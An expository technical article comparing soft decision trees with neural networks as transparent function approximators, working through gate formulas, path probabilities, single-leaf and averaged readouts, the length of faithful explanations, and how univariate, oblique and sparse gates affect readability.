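# Soft decision trees and neural networks compared as transparent function approximators

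## What is a soft decision tree?

A soft decision tree is a machine-learning model that has the shape of a decision tree but learns like a neural network. An ordinary decision tree puts an input through a series of yes-or-no tests and follows one branch after each. A soft tree gives each branch a probability, sends the input down both branches at once, and averages the predictions at the ends. The probabilities change smoothly with the numbers inside the tree, so gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small corrections, can also train the tree.

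Much of the interest in soft trees comes from the hope that they will be easier to explain than neural networks. Networks often predict better than trees, but it is hard to say why a network gave a particular answer, while a tree looks readable. Whether a person can read a soft tree depends on what the tree computes.

### From yes-or-no tests to gates

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) describes a small tree, fitted to simulated data, that decides whether a bank should approve a credit application. The tree first tests whether the applicant already has a loan with the bank, and rejects the application if so. Otherwise, it rejects applicants with a balance below 10,354.5 and approves the rest if they are older than 26.5. This is a hard tree because each input follows exactly one path from the root (the top node) to a leaf (an end point).

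*Soft Decision Trees* (İrsoy, Yıldız and Alpaydın, 2012) describes an ordinary, hard decision tree recursively. Each internal node tests the input to choose one of its two subtrees, and the node's output is the output of that subtree.

The selection is abrupt. In Marton's tree, a balance of 10,354 leads to refusal and a balance of 10,355 leads to the age test. Moving the threshold slightly leaves most applicants' results unchanged, and any result that does change jumps. Gradient descent needs a slope to follow, which a step function lacks. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, give this as the reason ordinary decision trees cannot take part in the end-to-end training of neural networks. Li, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Neural Trees*, point out another weakness of hard trees, which is that an input sent down the wrong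 branch cannot return to the right one.

A soft tree replaces the test at each internal node i with a gate, a function that gives the probability of taking the right branch:

pᵢ(x) = σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the list of input features, wᵢ holds one weight for each feature, wᵢ·x is the weighted sum of the features, and bᵢ is a constant. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. The left branch has probability 1 − pᵢ(x). *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017) uses this form. In İrsoy and colleagues' version, the gate gives the probability of the left branch, and flipping the signs of the weights and the constant turns one form into the other.

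Suppose a gate replaces the balance test, with a weight of 1/1,000 on the balance and a constant of −10.3545. A balance of 10,354 now goes right with probability 0.4999 and a balance of 10,355 with probability 0.5001, so there is no longer an abrupt jump between them. The probability is 0.88 at 12,354.5 and 0.12 at 8,354.5.

That gate is soft, but it depends on a single feature, so its split is univariate. In Frosst and Hinton's trees, every gate uses a weighted sum of all the features, which makes the splits oblique. Softness and obliqueness are separate choices, though they are usually combined, and each makes a tree harder to read for a different reason.

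The size of the weights sets how sharp a gate is. According to *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm* (Jordan and Jacobs, 1993), both sides contribute equally along the boundary where the gate gives 0.5, and one side dominates away from it. Larger weights make this transition more abrupt. If all the weights are zero, the gate splits every input in the same proportion, so it tests nothing. Frosst and Hinton also multiply wᵢ·x + bᵢ by a number β before applying the sigmoid, to keep the gates from becoming too soft. The inverse, 1/β, is the temperature, and as it approaches zero, the gate turns back into a yes-or-no test.

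### Path probabilities and the averaged output

An input reaches every leaf of a soft tree to some degree. That degree is the path probability, the product of the branch probabilities from the root to the leaf ℓ:

P(ℓ | x) = ∏ pᵢ(x) × ∏ (1 − pⱼ(x))

The first product is over the nodes where the path turns right, and the second is over the nodes where it turns left. Each node splits the probability that reaches it between its two branches, so the path probabilities of all the leaves add up to 1.

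Each leaf holds a leaf distribution Q(k | ℓ), a fixed probability for every class k. Training sets these probabilities, and afterwards they are the same for every input. To keep them positive and make them sum to 1, Frosst and Hinton learn one unrestricted number φ for each class at each leaf and apply the softmax function, which divides e to the power of each number by the total over the classes. The averaged output then weights each leaf distribution by its path probability:

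y(k | x) = Σ P(ℓ | x) · Q(k | ℓ), summed over all leaves ℓ

Take a tree of depth 2 that sorts inputs into classes A and B, with three gates and four leaves. For one particular input the root sends 0.6 to the right. The left child sends 0.01 of what it receives to the right, and the right child sends 0.55. (The weighted sums plus constants behind these three probabilities are about 0.41, −4.60 and 0.20.)

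| Leaf | Path | Path probability | Leaf's probability of A | Contribution to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left, left | 0.4 × 0.99 = 0.396 | 0.9 | 0.3564 |
| 2 | left, right | 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004 | 0.5 | 0.0020 |
| 3 | right, left | 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 | 0.1 | 0.0270 |
| 4 | right, right | 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.0990 |

The contributions add up to a probability of 0.484 for A, which leaves 0.516 for B, so the tree predicts B. The leaf with the largest share gives A a probability of 0.9, so a readout that used only that leaf would have returned A.

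The order of averaging and applying the softmax also matters a little. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (Yang, 2026) uses the same kind of gates and path probabilities but averages the raw numbers φ before applying the softmax. With the leaves in the table, that would raise A from 0.484 to 0.499.

Routing can also be spread out in practical models. *QDSP* (2026) presents a clinical model that predicts death or cerebral palsy in infants of very low birth weight, with a soft tree of depth 3 as one component. In one case that the model classified correctly, with a predicted probability of 0.9997, the most probable leaf held only 0.170 of the path probability. An even spread over the eight leaves would have given each 0.125. Highlighting the most probable path in a diagram of that tree would show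 the strongest tendency in the routing, but that path carries only a small share of the probability.

### Origins

The design predates the name "soft decision tree". Jordan and Jacobs (1991), in *Hierarchies of adaptive experts*, built a network that splits its input space into nested regions and learns a separate mapping in each, and they trained it by gradient ascent. They developed this into the hierarchical mixture of experts (Jordan and Jacobs, 1994), which has gates at the internal nodes and small linear models, the "experts", at the leaves. They trained it mainly with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating which expert accounts for each example and refitting the experts. İrsoy and colleagues (2012) replaced the expert at each leaf with a constant and grew the tree node by node, whereas Jordan and Jacobs had fixed its structure in advance. Frosst and Hinton (2017)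 returned to a fixed structure and trained the tree by distillation, that is, to imitate the outputs of a neural network. They call their model a hierarchical mixture of "bigots" because each leaf gives the same distribution for every input. Li and colleagues place all of these models in a wider family of "neural trees" that dates from around 1990, and they count among its forerunners the fuzzy decision tree, which also lets an input belong partly to several branches.

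### The same parts in a neural network

A small feed-forward network can start from the same building block. Each unit j in its first hidden layer computes

hⱼ(x) = σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

and this is the formula of a gate. The models differ in what they do with the result. In the network, a unit in the second layer computes σ(u·h(x) + c), where h(x) is the list of first-layer outputs, u holds a weight for each of them and c is a constant. Any further layers repeat the step, and the last one converts its weighted sums into class probabilities with a softmax. The second layer never sees x itself. In a soft tree every gate works directly on x, however deep it sits, and the tree multiplies the gate values along each path.

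Suppose three hidden units output 0.6, 0.01 and 0.55, the same values as the gates in the table. In the tree, the root's 0.6 means that 60% of the probability goes to leaves 3 and 4. In the network, each unit in the next layer multiplies the 0.6 by its own weight, positive in some units and negative in others, then adds the other two weighted values and passes the sum through another sigmoid.

Frosst and Hinton contrast a neural network's hierarchical features with a decision tree's hierarchical decisions. A network builds features out of other features. They argue that people can work out what activates a unit in the first hidden layer and what effect a unit in the last one has, but that both are obscure for units in the layers between, and that the effect of any unit depends on the others in its layer. A network can also reach reliable decisions by adding up a very large number of weak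 regularities, some of them accidents of the training sample, and nothing inside it shows which ones are accidental. A decision tree reaches its answer through a fairly short sequence of decisions, each about the raw input.

This correctly describes how the two models are wired, but it somewhat overstates how easy the soft tree is to understand, because with the averaged output each gate's effect also depends on the other gates. In the example, the left subtree gives A a probability of 0.896 and the right subtree gives it 0.21, so moving a further 0.1 of the probability from left to right at the root lowers A by about 0.069. Changing either of the lower gates changes that figure. A decision about the raw input can also be hard to read. Yang observes that when a gate has sizeable weights on many features, it is hard to see what any one feature does.

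One difference between soft trees and neural networks remains despite these objections. *Distributed Decision Trees* (İrsoy and Alpaydın, 2014) calls the representation in a soft tree local because the leaves share a fixed total weight, so when one leaf gains weight, the others lose it. Hidden units share no such total, so any combination of them can be active together.

### Approximation, transparency and faithfulness

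Soft trees and neural networks are both function approximators. Each is a formula with adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers so that the outputs come close to those of a function known only through examples. Jordan and Jacobs describe tree algorithms this way, as methods that divide the input space into nested regions and fit a simple surface in each. İrsoy and colleagues illustrate this with noisy points scattered around a sine wave. A hard tree can only approximate the wave in steps and used 19 leaves, while a soft tree, whose output changes smoothly from one leaf's value to the next, reached comparable accuracy with four.

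A model can fit a function closely without being transparent. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes three meanings of "transparent". A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether anyone can prove that it converges to a unique solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) adopts these categories and keeps its standard decision trees simulatable by limiting their depth.

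Such a limit is necessary because a tree's shape guarantees none of the three. Lipton argues that a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) reports a soft tree with 63 gates, 64 leaves and 445 trainable parameters, nearly as many as the neural network it is compared with, and states that both models offer little or no interpretability. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) write in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, "Inherent interpretability is a claim until proven otherwise." Transparency therefore has to be checked for each soft tree.

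Their test is faithfulness, which means how accurately an explanation reflects the process behind a model's prediction. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that is persuasive but wrong about the model. They also think strict faithfulness is rarely attainable for complex models and want it measured by degrees. The distinction has lasted, but faithfulness remains difficult to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating it as an open problem.

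A soft tree's formula is short and names every intermediate quantity, so an explanation of the tree can be compared with it. For most neural networks, nobody has a readable account of the process to use in this way. A faithful explanation of a soft tree can be defined as one that contains what someone would need to reproduce the model's output, either exactly or within a stated error. In the example, an exact explanation has to include all four leaves, while one that tolerates an error of 0.004 can leave out the second leaf.

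The gates of a soft tree distilled from a network explain the tree's own predictions, but they don't make the network any easier to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its steps also match the model's internal ones. The tree is trained only for behavioural faithfulness. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) warns that an imitation can agree with the original almost everywhere and still rely on completely different features. Frosst and Hinton avoid the problem by using the tree in place of the network after training, and they say openly that the tree works in a completely different way.

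### One prediction and the whole model

Explaining a single prediction is easier than understanding a whole model. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, note that a person can understand a small tree as a whole, which explains every prediction it makes. A large tree may be too much to grasp, but if it is not too deep, the tests along one path still explain the prediction at the end of that path. The explanation is a list of conditions that all hold, for example that feature 2 is above 0.5, feature 4 is true and feature 10 is below −1. In Marton's credit tree, one of the three tests is enough to explain the prediction for an applicant with an existing loan.

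Lipton points out that as a tree gets deeper, its number of nodes can grow much faster than the length of a path through it, and suggests that simulatability may therefore come in two kinds. For example, a full binary tree of depth 8 has 255 internal nodes, but each path passes through only 8 of them. Someone might reasonably say that each decision in that tree is transparent even though the tree as a whole is opaque.

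A soft tree with an averaged output loses this advantage of hard routing. Every gate contributes to every prediction, so an exact explanation of a single case must include all 255 gates.

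## How long is a faithful explanation of one prediction?

The figure of 255 gates applies to a soft tree that averages over its leaves. The same trained tree can instead answer from a single leaf, which usually makes its explanations much shorter but can change the answer. An explanation is therefore faithful only if it uses the same readout as the model, meaning the same rule for turning leaf distributions into a prediction.

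### Four readouts

Two alternatives to the average return the distribution of a single leaf. Li and colleagues distinguish the leaf with the greatest path probability from the leaf reached by the greedy path, which takes the more likely branch at every gate. Sampling a path also leads to one leaf, but each branch is chosen at random with the probability assigned by the gate.

These rules can give different predictions. In the depth-2 tree described earlier, the four leaves have path probabilities of 0.396, 0.004, 0.27 and 0.33. Leaf 1 is the most probable, and it favours A. The greedy path turns right at the root (0.6) and right again (0.55), which leads to leaf 4 and a prediction of B.

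| Readout | Prediction in the example | What an exact explanation contains |
|---|---|---|
| Average over leaves | B, with probability 0.516 | Every gate and every leaf distribution |
| Most probable leaf | A, with probability 0.9 | The gates on the path, one leaf distribution, and any other gates needed to rule out a more probable leaf |
| Greedy path | B, with probability 0.7 | The gates on the path and one leaf distribution |
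| Sampled path | Varies: leaf 1 in 39.6% of runs, leaf 3 or 4 in 60% | The gates on the path, the random number drawn at each, and one leaf distribution |

The greedy path misses leaf 1, the most probable leaf, because the right side of the tree has more total probability. That probability is split between two leaves, while nearly all of the left side's is in leaf 1. Li and colleagues warn that greedy routing is prone to such local optima. In this example, though, the greedy path's prediction agrees with the average, unlike leaf 1's.

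### Counting the numbers

An oblique gate on p input features holds p + 1 numbers. In a full tree of depth d, the gates on one path hold d(p + 1) numbers, and all the gates together hold (2ᵈ − 1)(p + 1). In a tree of depth 8 with 784-pixel images as input, the gates on one path hold 6,280 numbers and all the gates hold 200,175, about 32 times as many. With ten classes, each leaf distribution adds 10 numbers, or 2,560 for all 256 leaves. A ninth level would add 785 numbers to the path and roughly double the total for the tree.

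Frosst and Hinton, who trained trees of this size on handwritten digits, found that averaging the leaves' distributions gave marginally better test accuracy than using the most probable leaf. They used the most probable leaf anyway, because they judged the gain too small to justify an exponentially more complex explanation. Their training method suits that choice because it scores each leaf's distribution against the target instead of scoring the average.

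They describe the explanation of a prediction as the list of filters (the gates' weights) along the path and the yes-or-no decision at each. That list is enough for someone who already accepts that the path leads to the most probable leaf. In the example, however, the list for leaf 1 would begin with a left turn at a gate that gives a probability of 0.6 to the right. The reason for that turn is off the path, at the gate on the other side of the tree, which splits the 0.6 into 0.27 and 0.33, both less than leaf 1's 0.396.

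### When one path is enough

This difficulty does not arise when one leaf holds more than half of the probability, because the greedy path then leads to the most probable leaf. The other leaves together hold less than half, so none of them can be more probable. The leaf's probability is the product of the branch probabilities on its path, none of which exceeds 1, so each must be above 0.5 and the greedy path takes every one of those branches. The gates on the path are therefore enough to prove that the greedy leaf is the most probable one.

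This condition is hard to meet in a deep tree, where eight branch probabilities of 0.9 multiply to only 0.43. The path may still be enough to identify the most probable leaf, because its gates also determine how much probability goes down each side branch, and no leaf there can hold more than that. If every gate on the path gives 0.9 to the branch taken, no side branch receives more than 0.1, so no other leaf can match the one with 0.43. In the depth-2 example, the side branch at the root receives 0.6, which is more than leaf 1 holds, so a reader has to check inside that branch too.

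The probability m of the most probable leaf limits how many gates must be examined to confirm that no leaf is more probable. The probabilities of the nodes at each level sum to 1, so at most 1/m nodes per level can have probability m or more, and only their gates need examining. In the clinical model discussed earlier, the most probable leaf had probability 0.170. In a full tree of depth 8, checking such a leaf would involve at most five gates per level and 32 of the 255 gates in total. Li and colleagues write that either single-leaf readout requires interpreting only the gates along one path. That is true of the greedy path, but the most probable leaf can require several times as many gates.

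### Leaving leaves out of the average

An explanation of the averaged output can also be shorter than the whole tree if it tolerates some error. Suppose it keeps a set S of leaves with total path probability M and rescales their weights to add up to 1:

ỹ(k | x) = (1/M) · Σ P(ℓ | x) · Q(k | ℓ), summed over the leaves ℓ in S

Let r(k | x) be the corresponding average over the leaves left out. The full output is a mixture of the two, y = Mỹ + (1 − M)r, and therefore

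y − ỹ = (1 − M)(r − ỹ)

The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of their absolute differences over the classes, and is never more than 1. The shortened output is therefore within 1 − M of the full one. Keeping 95% of the probability (M = 0.95) changes no class probability by more than 0.05.

A small error can still change the predicted class when two classes are close. Let a be the top class of the shortened output and b any other class. In the worst case the omitted leaves all give b a probability of 1, so

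y(a) − y(b) ≥ M(ỹ(a) − ỹ(b)) − (1 − M)

The predicted class cannot change if class a leads every other class in ỹ by more than (1 − M)/M. The required lead is 0.11 when M = 0.9 and 0.67 when M = 0.6. When M is 0.5 or less, no lead is large enough. Checking this condition requires only the gates on the kept paths, because they determine M.

Dropping leaf 2 from the example leaves M = 0.996. The probability of A changes by less than 0.0001, within the bound of 0.004, and B's lead of 0.031 exceeds the required 0.004. But the explanation still needs all three gates, because the gate above leaf 2 is also the gate above leaf 1. The explanation's length depends on the number of distinct gates on the kept paths. Five leaves in a full tree of depth 8 need at most 32 gates, while five leaves at depth 4 need between 7 and 12 of the tree's 15.

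Keeping only leaves 3 and 4 removes a gate. These leaves hold 0.6 of the probability and give B a lead of 0.58, just short of the 0.67 that would guarantee the class. But the class can still be proved using the stored leaf distributions. Neither omitted leaf gives A more than 0.9, so A's full probability is at most 0.126 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.486, however the missing gate divides the remaining 0.4 between them. Two gates and four short leaf distributions are therefore enough to prove that the average predicts B, but not to recover B's exact probability of 0.516.

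### How many leaves matter?

The savings depend on how widely the routing spreads an input. One measure is the effective number of leaves, the exponential of the entropy of the path probabilities:

N = exp(−Σ P(ℓ | x) ln P(ℓ | x))

N is 1 when one leaf has all the weight, and it equals the number of leaves when the weight is spread evenly. In the example, N is about 3.0, which fits a tree with three leaves of substantial weight and one with very little.

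The entropy over the leaves can also be broken down by gate to show where the spread comes from. *Rooted Trees with Probabilities Revisited* (2013) states the Leaf Entropy Lemma, by which this entropy is the sum of each gate's entropy multiplied by the probability of reaching that gate. In the example, the root contributes 0.673, the right gate 0.413 and the left gate 0.022. The total is 1.108, which gives e¹·¹⁰⁸, or about 3.0, effective leaves. A gate with a nearly even split therefore lengthens an explanation far more if it is near the root than if the input hardly reaches it. Small uncertainties also add up. If every gate in a tree of depth 8 splits its input 0.9 to 0.1, the effective number of leaves is about 13.5.

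Measurements on trained trees vary widely. In *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data*, Bertsimas, Everest and colleagues (2024) trained trees to classify small colour photographs, with a convolutional filter at each gate and a linear function at each leaf. They counted the images for which the k most probable leaves hold at least half of the probability, and compared ordinary training with training that penalises spreading probability evenly across the leaves.

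| Depth | Leaves counted | Images that reach half, without penalty | Images that reach half, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 of 16 | 10% | 85% |
| 6 | 15 of 64 | 7% | 86% |
| 8 | 50 of 256 | 44% | 83% |

Without the penalty, the depth-4 tree needs more than five leaves to reach half of the probability for nine images out of ten. The penalty greatly reduces this number, but one half is a lenient threshold, because at exactly half the truncation bound allows an error of 0.5 and cannot guarantee the class.

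Other trees lose almost no accuracy when they answer from one path. In *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020) trained a soft tree of depth 9 to recognise 200 species of bird. A convolutional network processes the picture, and each gate measures how closely some patch of the result matches a learned prototype, such as a red chest. The most probable leaf gave the same class as the average over all leaves for 99.9% of test images, and the greedy path did so for 98.7%. Accuracy was 82.20% with the average, 82.19% with the most probable leaf and 82.07% with the greedy path. A path had 8.3 gates on average, whereas the whole tree had about 202 after the researchers removed uninformative parts.

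*ResOT* (2020) reports a similar result for oblique trees that classify neural signals. The trained gates routed samples with very little uncertainty, and rounding each gate to 0 or 1 did not reduce performance.

Agreement on the class does not show that the probabilities agree or that one leaf holds most of the weight. Another possible reason for the agreement is that most leaves of the bird tree either learned a single species or stayed close to an even distribution over all 200. A leaf with an even distribution adds the same amount to every class, so leaving it out cannot change which class comes first, however much path probability it holds. The figure of 8.3 gates counts only prototypes. Each match also depends on the convolutional network, which an explanation starting from the pixels would have to include.

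Omitting leaves can matter more in other trees. *Adaptive Neural Trees* (2018) describes trees that contain small neural networks and normally predict from a single path. When the researchers made six of these trees predict from the least probable leaf instead, error rates rose from 0.7–9.3% to 74–99%. The leaves had specialised in different inputs, so a low-probability leaf could disagree strongly with the leaf that the tree used. It would therefore be unsafe to assume that the truncation error in such a tree is far below its bound.

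### Sampled paths

*End-to-end Feature Selection Approach for Learning Skinny Trees* (2023) points out that although the routing in an averaged soft tree is described with probabilities, the prediction is an expected value, which is a deterministic function of the input. A tree that samples its path is random, so the same input can produce different answers on different runs.

For one run of such a tree, a single path is a complete explanation. Suppose the example tree turns right whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below the gate's probability. It draws 0.72 at the root, where the probability is 0.6, and turns left. At the next gate, where the probability is 0.01, it draws 0.35, turns left again and returns leaf 1's distribution, which gives A a probability of 0.9. Those two gates, two draws and one leaf distribution reproduce the output exactly, and the explanation omits nothing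 because the run never used the gate on the right. However, it doesn't show what would have happened with other draws, and a person who received A might reasonably want to know that most runs lead to a leaf that favours B. Showing that requires the path probabilities, which also depend on the gates off the path.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A 65 nm Trustworthy Hypoglycemia Forecasting Engine Achieving 11.3 nJ per Inference*, built a chip that uses this kind of routing. It uses two hours of glucose sensor readings to forecast whether the wearer's blood sugar will be dangerously low 30 minutes later. The chip computes the top three levels of the tree exactly and samples the levels below, down to a maximum depth of 12. When a pulse reaches a node, the node draws a four-bit random number, compares it with a stored probability and passes the pulse to one of its two children. Counters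 at the leaves record how many pulses arrive.

The chip sends many pulses and uses the totals to approximate the averaged output. On average over repeated runs, the estimate from N sampled paths equals the exact output (apart from the rounding of the gates to four bits), and its variance shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Cheng and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of an average, to choose N. To come within ε of the exact value with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to take

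N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Estimating the probability of one class to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 185 sampled paths, and estimating it to within 0.05 takes 738. Sampling N paths of depth d means visiting N·d gates, whereas the exact calculation visits all 2ᵈ − 1. At depth 12, the 185 paths make 2,220 visits, fewer than the tree's 4,095 gates. The 738 paths make 8,856 visits, so the exact calculation takes fewer steps at that precision.

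The chip reportedly uses 11.3 nanojoules per forecast and 0.226 per sample, which implies about 50 sampled paths per forecast. With 50 paths, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error at about 0.19 with 95% confidence, although computing the top levels exactly should make the typical error smaller. A single sampled path explains only its own output pulse, not the forecast. An exact explanation of the forecast has to cover the top seven gates and all 50 paths, or at most 457 gates in a full tree of depth 12. The per-sample energy figure comes from a tree with only 231 nodes, so 50 paths could pass through much of it.

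### Gates, weights or features?

So far the unit of length has been the gate or the number inside it. *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules* (Souza, Cicalese and colleagues, 2022) proposes counting features instead. It defines the explanation size of a leaf in a hard tree with univariate splits as the number of different features tested on the path to it. A path that tests only age, three times, has a depth of 3 but an explanation size of 1, because the tests combine into a single range of ages.

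They illustrate this with two trees of the same size and similar accuracy, fitted to data on faults in electric drives. In the tree built by CART, a standard method for growing hard trees, one leaf has a rule with conditions on three features. The corresponding leaf in their own tree assigns the same class to about as many training examples, but its rule only requires one feature to fall within a single range.

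Short explanations in this sense do not require very deep trees. Souza and colleagues prove that, for any set of n examples that a tree can classify without error, some tree has the smallest possible worst-case explanation size and a depth of at most 2D + log₂ n, where D is the smallest depth that any tree could achieve. The proof starts from a tree whose nodes have one branch for every value of a feature, so no path needs the same feature twice. It then replaces each node with a series of threshold tests on the same feature, placing the branches that receive the most examples after the fewest tests. This adds depth but no features. Souza and colleagues also prove that for some datasets no tree minimizes both worst-case explanation size and depth.

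Their practical algorithm favours tests on features that already appear on the path. They compared it with CART on 20 datasets, limiting both to depth 6. Its explanations averaged 2.93 features, compared with 3.97 for CART, and its average accuracy was 82.3%, compared with 82.2%. The results varied by dataset. For predicting credit card defaults, explanation size fell from 4.29 to 1.45 with no loss of accuracy. For recognising letters, it fell from 5.50 to 3.34, but accuracy dropped from 47.9% to 44.9%.

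This measure also applies to a soft tree with univariate gates if the tree predicts from its greedy path. If the tree averages over its leaves instead, every prediction depends on every feature tested anywhere in the tree, so reusing features along one path does little to shorten the explanation unless the other paths use them too. The measure is uninformative for oblique gates. The root of the 784-pixel tree uses all 784 features, so every path has an explanation size of 784, whatever its depth.

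Counting weights includes the extra gates, but it treats a negligible weight and a dominant one alike. Yang instead measures the effective number of features at a gate. Each weight's share is its absolute value divided by the sum of absolute values at the gate, and the effective number is the inverse of the sum of the squared shares. It is 1 when one feature has all the weight and p when all p features have equal weight. In soft trees of depth 6 that recognise digits from 64 pixels, the average gate had 45.28 effective features after ordinary training and 9.06 when training rewarded concentrated weights, and accuracy rose from 92.3% to 94.6%. In smaller trees that classify wines by 13 measurements, the number fell from 8.94 to 1.54, but accuracy also fell, from 100% to 93.9%.

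Marton observes that soft, oblique splits make a tree harder to interpret mainly at the level of the individual split. Yang's measure captures that difficulty but not the length of an exact explanation. The digit trees still have their small weights and still average over all their leaves, so reproducing an output exactly takes the same 4,095 gate parameters as before.

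## How does the test at each node affect what can be read?

Most of the gates discussed so far compute a weighted sum of features. A gate can also look at a single feature or contain a whole neural network. The choice affects how large the tree has to be and what a person finds on inspecting a node. Kontschieder, Fiterau and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Neural Decision Forests*, give a general form that covers most of the options:

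pᵢ(x) = σ(fᵢ(x))

Here fᵢ is any function that turns the input into one number. *Analyzing Tree Architectures in Ensembles via Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) lists several S-shaped functions that can replace the sigmoid σ. The choice of S-shaped function affects how gradually a gate splits its inputs, but fᵢ alone determines which features the gate responds to.

### Tests on a single feature

The simplest gate compares one feature xⱼ with a threshold t:

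f(x) = (xⱼ − t)/τ

When a gate tests a single feature, the reader sees a condition, such as "older than 26.5", and a temperature τ. This kind of gate is the easiest to read, but Li and colleagues warn that splitting on single features can produce huge trees.

A node can also divide a feature's range into more than two parts. Yang, Garcia Morillo and Hospedales (2018), in *Deep Neural Decision Trees*, do this with soft binning, in which n cut points β₁ < … < βₙ define n + 1 bins and a softmax gives the probability of each bin:

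π = softmax((w·xⱼ + c)/τ), where w = [1, 2, …, n + 1] and c = [0, −β₁, −β₁ − β₂, …]

Their example has cut points at 0.33 and 0.66. A value of 0.5 belongs in the middle bin, but that bin gets only 37% of the probability at a temperature of 1. It gets 72% at 0.1 and nearly all of it at 0.01. The cut points alone are therefore a poor guide to the routing when the temperature is high. With a single cut point, the formula reduces to the threshold gate above.

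The tree bins every feature and has a leaf for every combination of bins. One cut point per feature gives 1,024 leaves for 10 features, and about 4.4 trillion for the 42 features in a dataset of Connect Four positions. For datasets with more than 12 features, Yang and colleagues instead trained ten trees, each on ten random features, and took a majority vote, which they acknowledge makes the model less interpretable. On three of the four datasets treated this way, an ordinary decision tree was more accurate, in one case at 93.9% against 49.0%. Marton also notes that a path cannot test the same feature again with a different threshold.

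Training can also shorten these trees. If training moves a cut point outside the range of the data, every example falls on the same side of it and the test has no effect. On a small dataset about survival after surgery, training disabled two of the three features in all ten runs. The tree was 70.9% accurate, compared with 66.1% for an ordinary decision tree.

### Weighted sums of all the features

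In a dense oblique gate, f(x) = w·x + b, a reader can see one weight for every feature. A positive weight means high values of the feature favour the right branch. Bertsimas and colleagues read the gates of a tree that predicts deaths in intensive care from 14 risk factors. One gate sends patients with high temperature, bilirubin and blood urea nitrogen to the right, and patients with high sodium and potassium to the left.

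This summary lists only the features with the largest weights, so it gives the general direction of the test but not its result for a particular patient. The size of a weight also depends on the feature's units. A weight of 1 on age in years has the same effect as a weight of about 0.0027 on age in days, so the weights are comparable only if the features share a scale.

Reading more gates does not always reveal much more about the tree. When Bertsimas and colleagues trained the tree without a penalty for spreading an input over many leaves, gates at different nodes learned similar splits. The researchers suggest that such a tree may act like an ensemble of very similar classifiers. With the penalty, the gates generally learned different splits.

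Yang and colleagues take a stricter view and call a tree uninterpretable if every node uses all the features. But avoiding such nodes can require a much larger tree.

### The parity of eight bits

The trade-off is easy to calculate for parity. The input is eight features, each 0 or 1, and the tree has to determine whether the number of 1s is odd or even.

Flipping any one bit changes the parity of eight bits, so a path that skips a bit gives the wrong class for one of that bit's two values. A hard tree with univariate splits must therefore test all eight bits on every path, which requires 2⁸ = 256 leaves.

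An oblique test can instead give every bit a weight of 1 and compare the sum with a threshold. The sum has nine values, from 0 to 8, and neighbouring values have opposite parity, so each value needs its own leaf. Eight tests, with thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and so on to 7.5, separate the nine values, and a balanced tree needs at most four of them on any path. For an input with five 1s, the sum is above 3.5, not above 5.5, and above 4.5, so it must be 5 and the answer is "odd".

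| | Tests on single bits | Tests on the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 256 | 9 |
| Tests in the whole tree | 255 | 8 |
| Weights in the whole tree | 255 | 64 |
| Tests on the longest path | 8 | 4 |
| Weights on the longest path | 8 | 32 |
| Distinct features on the longest path | 8 | 8 |

The oblique tree is far smaller overall, but its explanation of a single prediction can contain four times as many weights. The number of distinct features stays the same, and no correct explanation could use fewer, because the output depends on every bit.

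The 32 weights are easy to understand once a reader notices that they are all equal, because every gate counts the 1s and only the thresholds differ. A trained tree would have slightly unequal weights. It would still compute parity exactly with the same thresholds if each weight were between 0.94 and 1.06, but the counting rule would be harder to spot among 64 different numbers. The gates also have to be sharp. With weights of 1 and a threshold of 3.5, a soft gate sends an input with four 1s to the right with a probability of only 0.62. Multiplying the weights and the threshold by 10 raises this to 0.993.

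Oblique gates are unusually easy to read on parity because their weights follow a simple pattern. A gate with eight unrelated weights has no similarly short description, so a reader has to take in every number.

### Gates with fewer features

A sparse oblique gate uses a weighted sum in which most of the weights are exactly zero. *Neural Oblivious Decision Ensembles for Deep Learning on Tabular Data* (2019) builds one as follows:

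f(x) = Σ aⱼxⱼ − t, where a = entmax(s)

The list s holds one trainable score per feature. Entmax, a relative of softmax, turns these scores into weights and can set some to exactly zero, so the gate compares a weighted average of a few features with a threshold. These trees also use the same test at every node on a level, so a tree of depth 6 has 6 different tests instead of 63. This makes an explanation of one tree's averaged output much shorter, but the full model combines many trees.

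Another method is to penalise weights during training, either separately in each gate or by feature across the whole model. If a per-gate penalty leaves three features in each of 15 gates, the tree has only 45 weights but could use 45 different features. If a per-feature penalty leaves the same ten features available to all 15 gates, the tree uses only ten features but may have 150 weights. The first tree has simpler gates, while the second needs fewer measurements. Explaining a prediction averaged over the second tree's leaves also involves fewer features.

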